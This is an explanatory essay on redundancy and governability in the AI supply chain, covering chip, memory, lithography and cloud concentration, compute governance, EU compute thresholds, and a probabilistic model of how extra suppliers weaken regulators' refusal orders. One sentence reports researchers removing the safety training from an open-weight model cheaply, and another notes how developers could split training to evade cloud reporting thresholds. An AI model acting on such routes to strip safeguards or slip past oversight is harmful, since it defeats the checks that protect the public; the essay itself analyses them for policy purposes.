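# Redundancy and Governability in AI Supply Chains

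## The layers AI is built from and where oversight acts on them

The AI supply chain is the series of industries that turns minerals into computing power and computing power into working AI models. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialized chips, and people measure it in chips or in the arithmetic operations those chips perform. Each stage of the chain is a layer. A dozen firms compete at some layers, while at others a single company or country supplies almost everyone and can disrupt all the later layers.

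Redundancy means having another supplier or route that can do the same job when one stops. Governability is how far a given authority can see, allocate and stop AI activity. Extra suppliers protect users against failure and pressure, but they also give the authority more firms to reach, so the two goals may conflict.

### From minerals to a running model

The chain begins with refined minerals. Silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust, and gallium, which chipmakers need in small amounts, is a by-product of processing aluminum ores. Neither is rare in the ground, but China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Governments already intervene at this layer. China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024,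 and the price of gallium outside China rose sharply.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns generally need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. According to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*, ASML says it has never shipped one to China. Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon create the patterns, using software mostly from three vendors. They then send their designs to a fabrication plant, which for leading AI chips is nearly always one of TSMC's in Taiwan.

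The processor that leaves that plant needs high-bandwidth memory and packaging before it is a finished AI chip. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. Packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging holds up the finished chip, and the scarce one changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck moved from packaging, in late 2024 and early 2025, to memory, which Epoch AI expects to stay short through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including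 the ASML machines.

Thousands of finished chips go into a data center, which supplies them with networking, cooling and electricity. Some AI developers own their data centers, but most rent chips remotely from a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest general cloud companies (the hyperscalers), hold 63 percent of that market, according to Akimitsu's figures.

Data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of world consumption, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The agency expects their demand to more than double by 2030, though Marciniak notes that such projections do not establish that AI will cause a global shortage. The more immediate problem is local, since a country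 can have enough power plants but lack the substations and lines to supply a particular site. Regulators can also act on this layer. In Ireland, where data centers took 22 percent of electricity demand in 2024, the utilities regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match the power they request.

The last two layers are the trained model and its hosting. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Hosting means running the model on suitable chips to answer users' requests. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone with enough hardware can host. Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, so the border checks that can stop a shipment of chips can't stop the spread of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

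### Training and running a model

To train a model, a developer repeatedly has it make predictions about a huge body of data, such as the next word of a text, and adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. Shorter rounds of further training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples, usually follow. All of this is arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations. Each operation is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts.

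A rough calculation shows that a single chip is far too slow to train a large AI model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, at 990 trillion operations a second, and assume that a training run achieves about 30 percent of it. At that rate, one H100 would need more than a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations, which is about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Ten thousand of them would need 39 days. The chips would also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers have tended to put the chips for one run in one place, with very fast links between them.

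AI training clusters have grown even as chips have improved. From 2010 the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the compute that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

Running a trained model is called inference. One copy needs far less hardware than training does, perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies to answer many people at once, which takes thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues collected estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that put inference at 80 to 90 percent of the workload. Both estimates are older than ChatGPT, so they are better evidence that inference dominates than of its exact share today. Frontier training is easier to oversee than inference because it happens in a few very large installations. Someone who has obtained a model's weights can run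 a copy on hardware that nobody would notice.

### Why compute is a point of control

Later work takes its idea of compute governance from a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which built on earlier ideas and policies to make a general argument for why hardware is the place to act. Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 work by T. Hwang, and governments were already subsidizing chip factories and using export controls, which require permission to send a product or technology abroad.

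AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and the paper argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it has four properties.

Large AI data centers are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households, and needs permits, cooling plant and a large building. Authorities can often find such a site from satellite images. But finding the building does not reveal what is running inside, and most large data centers do mainly ordinary computing.

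Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. While one person uses its capacity, nobody else can. Published data and algorithms are hard to restrict, and many people can use them at once. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Talent is much harder to measure. The supply chain for compute is concentrated, with TSMC and ASML as the clearest examples. Concentration strengthens the other three properties, because an authority with influence over a few manufacturers can count chips at their source and influence where they go. It can do this without affecting ordinary computing, since data-center AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

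From these properties the authors derive three capacities that an authority could gain, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A law could improve it by requiring cloud companies to check the identity of very large customers and report their usage. The companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much compute each customer uses. A low enough figure can rule out frontier model training without anyone reading the customer's data. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, called for a rule like this for foreign customers.

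Allocation means influencing which projects get compute. The National AI Research Resource in the United States is a modest example. It gives researchers outside the big technology companies access to computing they could not otherwise afford.

Enforcement is the power to prevent or respond to violations. A cloud company could demand audit results before it lets a developer launch a large deployment, and withdraw access if the developer breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues would have a regulator set the conditions, because a company that earns money from access has a reason to grant too much of it. These measures work only if the developer cannot take the same job to another cloud company that sets no such conditions. Sastry and colleagues also describe controls inside the hardware, such as chips that connect at full speed only to a fixed number of other approved chips, but they call these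 highly speculative.

The four properties rest on easily checked facts about factories, power use and physical goods, but the capacities were mostly proposals in 2024, and few had any record in practice. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. In their own summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion of a bias toward AI developers "healthy".

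The method also misses some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. Researchers spent $200 and used one chip to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model. Better algorithms also lower the compute needed for any given ability every year. One reply is that the most capable models at any moment will still need the most compute, so regulators will still be able to oversee the few developers that train them. That holds for the newest dangers, as long as more compute keeps producing more ability, but overseeing those developers does little about older abilities once they need much less compute.

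### The compute threshold

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which extra legal duties apply. The best-known one is in the European Union's AI Act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A lower figure, 10^23, is one of the Commission's tests for whether a model is general-purpose at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

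A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate compute before training starts, and compute tracks general ability well enough to identify models that deserve a closer look. But compute is a poor measure of danger in any single case, which is probably why the Act treats the threshold only as a presumption.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) put the number above 10^25 operations at three or four. Epoch AI has since identified 33, in a list that ends with models from mid-2025, and could not rule out 22 more. Many of these are estimates, and where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number at between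 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would delay this growth only briefly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 three years later. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold, but as of July 2026 it was still 10^25.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

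These duties fall on the developer, no matter how many companies it rents chips from. A reporting rule for cloud companies is weaker here because each company knows only how many chip-hours it sold, so a developer that splits its training among several could stay below the reporting threshold at each one.

### The property that cuts both ways

Three of the four properties would survive if the market had more suppliers. If ten companies made EUV machines, an AI data center would still draw megawatts of power, and inspectors could still count its chips and disconnect its users. Control at the source would weaken, because an authority would have to deal with ten companies, some perhaps in countries that do not share its aims.

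Yet the same concentration makes the chain fragile. An earthquake in Taiwan, a failure at ASML or another government's export ban could stop production for everyone downstream, and the gallium ban deliberately exploited this kind of dependence. Using concentration to govern can also reduce it. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain free of American involvement, which would weaken this means of control. Buyers who fear being cut off have a similar reason to want a second source. Can the chain gain enough suppliers to survive the loss of one, and still leave an authority able to see how people use its products, decide who gets them and stop particular uses?

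## What a chokepoint is and what redundancy is

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain where a firm or state can cut off or watch those downstream because they have no adequate substitute. At many weak points in the AI supply chain, either no one has that control or users do have a substitute. A second supplier helps with some of these weak points much more than with others.

### Chokepoints, bottlenecks and single points of failure

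Writers on AI often use "chokepoint" and "bottleneck" interchangeably. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes both as places where a few actors control a flow that others need.

A bottleneck is whatever is scarcest at the moment and therefore limits how much the whole chain can produce, whether or not anyone controls it. High-bandwidth memory is the current one for AI chips, and the electricity grid is another. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a connection, up from under two in 2008, according to figures that Akimitsu collected. The grid operators who run the queue could favor one applicant over another, but the wait would be long even if they ran it fairly.

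A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops everything that depends on it, whether or not anyone can use it for leverage. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a case from 2008, when a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables near the Egyptian coast and many people across South Asia and the Middle East lost their internet connections. The cut was an accident, and nobody could have used that patch of seabed to let some countries' traffic through and stop others'.

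In a concentrated market, a few sellers make most of the sales, but that alone does not create a chokepoint. By Akimitsu's figures, China refines 48 percent of the world's copper, enough to make copper refining highly concentrated by the usual measure. Yet if Chinese refiners turned a buyer away, the buyer could bid for copper refined elsewhere or for recycled copper, which supplies about a third of world use. The buyer would pay more but would probably get the copper.

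One place can be all of these at once. TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging for AI chips. Its capacity has run short, an earthquake could stop its production, and it can choose whom to serve.

A supplier that controls a hardware chokepoint can do much more harm by refusing to sell than by raising its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. Akimitsu applies this to gallium, which is a negligible part of the cost of a finished chip. If its share were 0.1 percent, doubling the price of gallium would raise the chip's cost by 0.1 percent, which few buyers would notice. But if the gallium does not arrive, the factory cannot make the chip at any price.

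### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" to describe how states exploit chokepoints for their own ends. Global networks often look decentralized at first, but newcomers prefer to connect where others already have, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew this way. European and American banks built it in the 1970s because they worried about depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries had come to depend on SWIFT.

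Control of a hub gives a state two kinds of power. The chokepoint effect is the ability to limit or penalize other people's use of the hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few watchers could observe everyone else, is the ability to collect information from whatever passes through the hub. Both go beyond a country's ordinary power to refuse to trade with another, because they let a state interfere in dealings between two other countries. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States.

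To use a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner cooperate. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging with the internet. In financial messaging, when the United States and its allies agreed, they could watch the traffic and cut countries off. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked domestic institutions that could make companies cut other states out of the network.

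Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term more broadly, as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This definition suits AI because it covers firms as well as states, and the party best placed to cut off a developer at short notice is often its cloud company.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits the AI supply chain unevenly. They tested it on finance and the internet, and had only anecdotal evidence about supply chains for physical goods. The chokepoint effect carries over easily, as China's gallium ban shows, but monitoring is harder for manufacturers. ASML knows who bought each of its lithography machines, but it learns little from a sale about the models later trained on the resulting chips. A cloud company can see how much computing its customers use, but a customer it turns away may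 find another cloud. The visibility and enforcement that Sastry and colleagues want regulators to get from compute are the same two effects used for a different purpose, and a regulator may have to get them from different layers of the supply chain.

### An index of concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share in percent. Four suppliers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 10,000, the maximum, and two equal suppliers give 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, about 3.3 for the four in the example. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

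Akimitsu puts the layers of AI on this scale, as of July 2026. The last column of the table divides 10,000 by each score.

| Layer | What the shares measure | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model usage | Use of each company's models on one platform, OpenRouter | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue from cloud infrastructure services | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shares of the three makers | 4,174 | 2.4 |
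| Advanced packaging | TSMC's share, 90 percent | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML's share, 100 percent | 10,000 | 1 |

The packaging score is 90 squared, or 8,100. Akimitsu's scores are minimums because they leave out the squares of small suppliers that are grouped together in the data. The omission hardly matters here, since the score would be only 8,200 even if a single firm held the other 10 percent.

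The AI supply chain is more concentrated closer to its physical inputs, but most public debate about competition in AI is about the models. Competition authorities have the least power where concentration is highest. They can block a merger between two cloud companies, but they can't create a second maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so governments turn to export controls and subsidies.

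A score depends heavily on what one counts. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many companies' models, and its figures leave out people who use a developer's own app directly. The cloud score uses revenue instead of installed computing capacity, which would matter more to a developer looking for thousands of AI chips. Cen and colleagues calculated the same index from deals and other ties between companies found in more than 13,000 public documents. For computing hardware they got the equivalent of about 540, which looks like an open market, but they note that the figure would probably be higher if they weighted companies by revenue. TSMC is the most upstream supplier in their network, yet it is not among the fifteen organizations with the most links.

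Counting countries instead of firms changes the result too. Frontier model production scored about 490 by developer in 2025. Akimitsu gets about 5,500 by developer's country for the first seven months of 2026, because American and Chinese organizations produce nearly all of these models.

The index also covers only one layer at a time. A market split evenly between two chip designers scores 5,000 whether they use two factories or one. Electricity has no score, since the limit there is wires and permits. A low score doesn't mean that customers can easily switch suppliers. Marciniak notes that European competition authorities have identified switching costs as a possible source of lock-in. A company with its data and software in one cloud may be unable to move quickly to another, even if there are six others.

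### The firm, its home state and the state where it operates

A firm can have its headquarters in one country and its factories in another, so it is not always obvious who holds a chokepoint. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the chain into 137 elements, such as helium or chip design. For 47 countries and territories, it separately records which elements local firms supply and which are produced on local soil by any firm. Firms with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine elements, while production and operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnamese firms supply one element, but Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the work of contractors who assemble and test chips. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link proves that the government controls the activity.

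An American cloud company with a data center in Ireland can close a customer's account. The United States, as the company's home state, may be able to order it to refuse certain customers wherever they are. Ireland, as the host state, decides whether the data center gets a grid connection and can send inspectors into it. Adding a second American company with a data center in Germany would protect a customer against a power shortage in Ireland, but not against an order from Washington.

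Governments may overlook many of the places where they hold or lack a position. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that a third of the 137 elements never appear in them. About a third of all references are to just four elements: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on hosting data, and national datasets. Their count of positions doesn't measure redundancy, because ten firms that supply the same element from the same country count as one position, just as one firm would.

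### What redundancy is

To engineers, redundancy means a second way of doing the same job, and they associate it with safety, though in everyday speech the word suggests waste. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains this difference in a study of how aviation regulators rely on redundancy. The design principle goes back to John von Neumann, who in the 1950s was working with computers made of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts.

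Some backups work all the time, like the engines of an airliner, any one of which can keep the plane in the air. Others sit idle until someone needs them, like an emergency generator. A developer can likewise split its daily work between two clouds, or use one and keep an idle account with the other.

Spare capacity is capacity that nobody is using. It lets a company handle a surge in demand, but if it is at the company's existing supplier, the company loses it along with everything else when that supplier stops. Redundancy still depends on spare capacity, because a developer that divides its work evenly between two full clouds loses half its computing power if either one stops.

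A stockpile delays the effect of a cutoff, so a factory with six months' supply of gallium can run for six months after an export ban. Nobody can stockpile computing time, because an hour when a chip sits idle can't be used later. But a developer can stockpile chips, which keep working after new sales stop.

The possibility of building another source is weaker than either. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product from which producers recover gallium, but they recover almost none of its gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the gallium that the world now produces. A second supplier tends to close if nobody pays to keep it open. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan once produced gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

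Diversity means that the alternatives differ in kind, so the same fault is less likely to affect them all. Identical backups are redundant without being diverse. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance software generated a number too big for the computer to handle, and the computer shut down. Its identical backup failed for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Designing backups separately helps, but they may still fail together. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Diversity without redundancy is also common. For example, a developer may own two kinds of AI chip but have software that runs on only one of them.

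A second supplier is a backup only if the developer can move its workloads there in time. The data and model weights must already be there, or the developer must be able to copy them quickly. The software must also run on the second supplier's chips, and that supplier must have enough spare capacity.

An idle backup can also break without anyone noticing. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control, which kept a second sliding part in reserve. The system rarely used that part, so it could fail unnoticed and leave the plane one more failure away from disaster. An idle cloud account that nobody has tried switching to carries the same risk.

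Redundancy contributes to resilience, which is the ability to keep operating, or recover quickly, after a failure, shortage or deliberate cut-off. Stockpiles and fast repairs also contribute.

### When the backups fail together

The standard way to calculate how much a backup helps is to multiply the suppliers' separate chances of failing, which is valid only if the failures are independent. They are not independent in a common-cause failure, where one event disables several supposedly separate suppliers at once. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of such a failure as an instrument fault. The plane had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged all the engines within minutes of each other. They restarted only after the plane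 had glided out of the ash cloud.

*Redundancy Killers* (1998), a paper for designers of safety-critical systems, divides pairs of failures into unrelated ones, those in which the first failure causes the second, and those with a shared outside cause. Two cloud providers might happen to break down in the same week. One might fail and send so many customers to the other that it fails too. A regional power cut might stop both. A government order can also be a shared outside cause. If one state can make both providers drop a customer, that customer has no independent backup against that state.

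Financial ties also create shared causes of failure. The OECD finds that companies in the AI computing market increasingly own stakes in one another and operate at several layers of the market. A customer may therefore pay two companies that would both be in trouble if the same investor ran short of money. Adding suppliers cannot reduce the risk of losing them all below the risk of an event that would stop every one of them.

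### Counting suppliers one layer at a time

A shared cause of failure may lie several steps back in the chain, so a buyer has to count its suppliers separately at each layer. Nvidia and AMD design competing AI chips, and TSMC makes leading chips for both. A developer that buys from both companies has two designers but only one manufacturer. If Nvidia raises its prices, refuses an order or ships a flawed design, the developer can turn to AMD. But an earthquake in Taiwan that stopped TSMC would cut off both supplies. A second manufacturer would fix that, but it would still need ASML's machines to print the finest patterns.

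Companies may not know that they share a supplier. Research that Akimitsu reviews finds that ordinary measures underestimate exposure to foreign shocks because links further upstream are hidden. Other studies in the review find that when a natural disaster hits a supplier, its customers lose most if the input is specialized and hard to replace. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory for AI chips are both specialized and hard to replace.

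Layers also differ in how quickly a failure reaches the user. If a data center loses power and its generators do not start, the models running there stop almost at once. If ASML stopped shipping machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they have, and data centers would run as before. The shortage would reach AI developers slowly, as chipmakers failed to expand and machines wore out. Relying on two clouds that share a grid is therefore a more urgent problem than depending on ASML, though the dependence on ASML would take far longer to fix.

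AI companies and governments looking for a second source often turn to one of four arrangements. In multi-provider training, a developer uses several compute suppliers, either for separate training runs or for parts of one run. A neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, that mainly rents out AI chips. Some developers build their own data centers and no longer need a cloud company for the work they do there. A sovereign stack is AI infrastructure that a state seeks to control at one or more layers. The table gives the typical case of each, and later sections cover the evidence.

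| Form | What it duplicates | What usually stays shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-provider training | The cloud company, and often the data center and its local grid | Chip manufacturing, memory and lithography; often the chip designer and the providers' home state |
| Neoclouds | The seller of computing time, beyond the hyperscalers | The chip designer and everything upstream of it; sometimes the investors |
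| Self-built data centers | The operator, so that no cloud company can close the account | Chips and everything upstream of them; the local grid, unless the site generates its own power |
| Sovereign stacks | The host state, often the operator, and in some plans the model developer | Imported chips, lithography and refined minerals; sometimes foreign cloud software |

None of these arrangements duplicates the chip factory, except a sovereign stack that includes one. Marciniak similarly argues that rented capacity and open weights make it easier for newcomers to enter the AI market, but that these newcomers still depend on advanced chips and the large clouds.

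### When a backup reduces safety

Adding backups can make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at American nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 11 attacks had led to calls for many more guards. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages from the article.

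One danger is that an extra component may fail in a way that destroys the others. In Sagan's example, another jet engine can keep a plane flying if the rest stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and bring the plane down by itself. If 40 percent of engine failures are of this kind, as Sagan supposes, and failures are rare, two engines are safer than one but three are more dangerous than one. Boeing used a similar analysis in deciding to put two engines on the 777.

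For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the theft of a model's weights. Each extra cloud company that hosts a copy can keep the service running if another goes down, but it also gives thieves one more place to steal the weights from. The developer can't recall a stolen copy, so a single theft is enough to lose control of the weights.

People also do less when they believe someone else is doing the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had joined reviews. The design researcher Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. Cloud companies could do the same if each assumed that another had already checked a shared customer.

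The last danger Sagan describes is overcompensation, in which people take larger risks because they trust the backup. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each critical joint of its booster rockets, and its managers knew that cold could stiffen them. On the night before the launch in January 1986, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold affected both seals, and the shuttle exploded. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch, or to procedures under which managers had come to accept the risk, so the case illustrates overcompensation but doesn't prove it. A developer that kept no computing power in reserve because it had a second cloud would be taking the same kind of risk.

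Whether these effects outweigh the benefit of a backup depends on their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied to Sagan by asking whether the effects were strong enough to make additional guards harmful at the staffing levels sites then had, and whether other factors might make each guard more effective as the force grew. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about failures that spread to every component. But a simulation of a generic system cannot show how large the effects are at a real site, let alone among cloud companies. Sagan's engine example suggests that his argument applies more strongly to a fifth supplier than to a second.

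Backups also need a mechanism to switch between them, and that mechanism can become a single point of failure. According to a 1993 report to the US aviation regulator, quoted by Downer, the parts that manage backups in fault-tolerant systems "just have to work correctly." Making the switch redundant would require another switch to manage it. A developer that uses one piece of software to route requests among three clouds can lose access to all three if that software fails.

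Norman adds a problem that Sagan does not list. When security measures get in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers defeat them, for instance by propping open a locked door. Similarly, if one cloud company checks its customers carefully and another does not, a developer with a deadline can avoid the check by switching companies. A common rule is a requirement that binds every interchangeable supplier, so customers cannot escape it by switching. Enforcing such a rule takes an authority with power over all the suppliers, and that authority may also be able to cut a customer off from all of them at once.

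## The argument that redundancy costs governability

A regulator that wants to stop a training run can seldom get at the chips directly. It goes to the company that supplies the computing power and orders it to refuse the customer, or to report what the customer is doing. The worry that extra suppliers weaken oversight starts there, and it has four steps:

1. Oversight works by getting suppliers to refuse a customer or report on it.
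2. Redundancy means that any one supplier is enough for the customer.
3. A refusal order therefore works only if every supplier the customer could use obeys it.
4. Each additional supplier makes it less likely that all of them will.

A customer with several suppliers can get service as long as one of them agrees to provide it, so an overseer who wants to stop the service needs every supplier to refuse. The size of this conflict depends on how often the suppliers fail at the same time and on whether each decides independently whether to obey the overseer.

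### A worked example

Suppose a developer can use any of three clouds, and each is out of service 5 percent of the time, or about 438 hours a year. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of real cloud companies. If the outages are independent, all three clouds will be down at once 0.0125 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or about one hour a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each company's outages come from a shared cause, such as a grid failure or a faulty update to software that all three run. Those events alone stop all three clouds 0.5 percent of the time. All three are then down at once about 0.51 percent of the time, or 45 hours a year, and a fourth cloud would reduce that by less than an hour.

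The same multiplication gives the regulator's chance of success, because a refusal order works only if all three companies obey it. If each company decides separately and has a 95 percent chance of obeying, the order succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 percent. If each has a 70 percent chance, perhaps because some of the companies are abroad, the order succeeds only 34.3 percent of the time.

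| Number of suppliers | All down at once, if outages are independent | All down at once, if a tenth of outages are shared | Order succeeds, if each obeys 95% of the time | Order succeeds, if each obeys 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 85.7% | 34.3% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% | 81.5% | 24.0% |

When suppliers share outages, a developer gets most of the reliability benefit of redundancy from its second supplier. A fourth adds almost no reliability but reduces the regulator's ability to govern the supply chain nearly as much as the second did.

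Real suppliers also differ in how willing they are to obey. If two of them obey 95 percent of the time and the third 70 percent, an order that all three must obey succeeds 63 percent of the time. If the third never obeys because it is in a country where the regulator has no influence, the order always fails, so adding that one supplier weakens oversight more than adding a dozen reliable ones.

Redundancy affects reports differently from refusals. A developer that uses one cloud at a time can pick one that does not report, but splitting a single job across three clouds gives the regulator three chances to hear about it. If each company independently reports with probability 70 percent, the regulator receives at least one report 97.3 percent of the time. Using several suppliers at once can therefore make a developer easier to detect, as long as each share of the job is large enough to trigger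 a report.

### When one rule binds every supplier

Now suppose a law requires every cloud company in the market, including these three, to refuse customers on an official list, and a single court hears any challenge. Suppose also that 95 percent of the time the order stands and all three companies obey, and that 5 percent of the time the court suspends it and none of them do. The order then succeeds 95 percent of the time, whether there are three suppliers or thirty, so adding suppliers no longer weakens oversight. The developer is still protected against accidents, because the law doesn't make the companies' power supplies or software fail together.

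No real rule would produce such perfect agreement. If each company also mistakenly served a listed customer 1 percent of the time, the order would succeed about 92 percent of the time with three companies and 94 percent with one. Extra suppliers would still make the order less likely to succeed, but by much less than when each company made its own decision.

Suppliers can therefore fail together or separately, and they can also obey together or separately. The table gives illustrative figures for three suppliers in two extreme cases, one where they share every outage and one where they share none.

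| | They obey together | They obey apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **They fail apart** | All down 0.0125% of the time; order succeeds 95% | All down 0.0125% of the time; order succeeds 85.7% |
| **They fail together** | All down 5% of the time; order succeeds 95% | All down 5% of the time; order succeeds 85.7% |

If three clouds use separate power grids and separate software but are all subject to one country's law, they fail independently and still have to follow the same rules. Customers get real backups against accidents, and the regulator keeps its authority over all three.

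If the same three clouds were in three countries with no shared rule, customers would be just as safe from outages, but a developer that one country turned away could go to another. The four-step argument is about this situation.

Three companies that rent space in one building, under one law, are easy to govern, but they can't back each other up if the building loses power. Moving one of them to another building under the same law would help customers without making the companies harder to regulate.

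The worst arrangement for both redundancy and governability is a set of companies in different countries that all run the same vendor's software. One bad update can stop them all, but a regulator has to persuade each company separately. The regulator's best option may be to work through the vendor, which can sometimes refuse service to all of them because they all depend on its software.

### The first alternative costs the most leverage

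In the example, a supplier either obeys or does not, and each added supplier reduces the chance of success by the same proportion. Economists who study sanctions get a different pattern by asking how much a cutoff would hurt. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or hegemon, that threatens to withhold goods or services from foreign firms unless they do what it wants. The model applies to AI only by analogy, because it concerns trade and finance and its hegemon seeks money or political concessions.

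A firm will give in to a demand if giving in costs less than losing the supply. The hegemon's power over the firm is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with full access and what it would earn after a cutoff, once it had switched to the best substitutes. Part of that gap comes from the higher price of a country's imports of an input when the hegemon withdraws its share of them. The price rises by the factor

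(1/(1−ω))^(1/(σ−1))

where ω is the share of those imports that the hegemon controls, between 0 and 1, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign source with another. If σ is 6, a 1 percent rise in one source's price relative to another's leads buyers to cut their relative purchases from it by about 6 percent. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. The table applies the formula to three values of ω.

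| Share the hegemon controls (ω) | Price factor for goods (σ = 6) | Price factor for finance (σ = 1.78) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |

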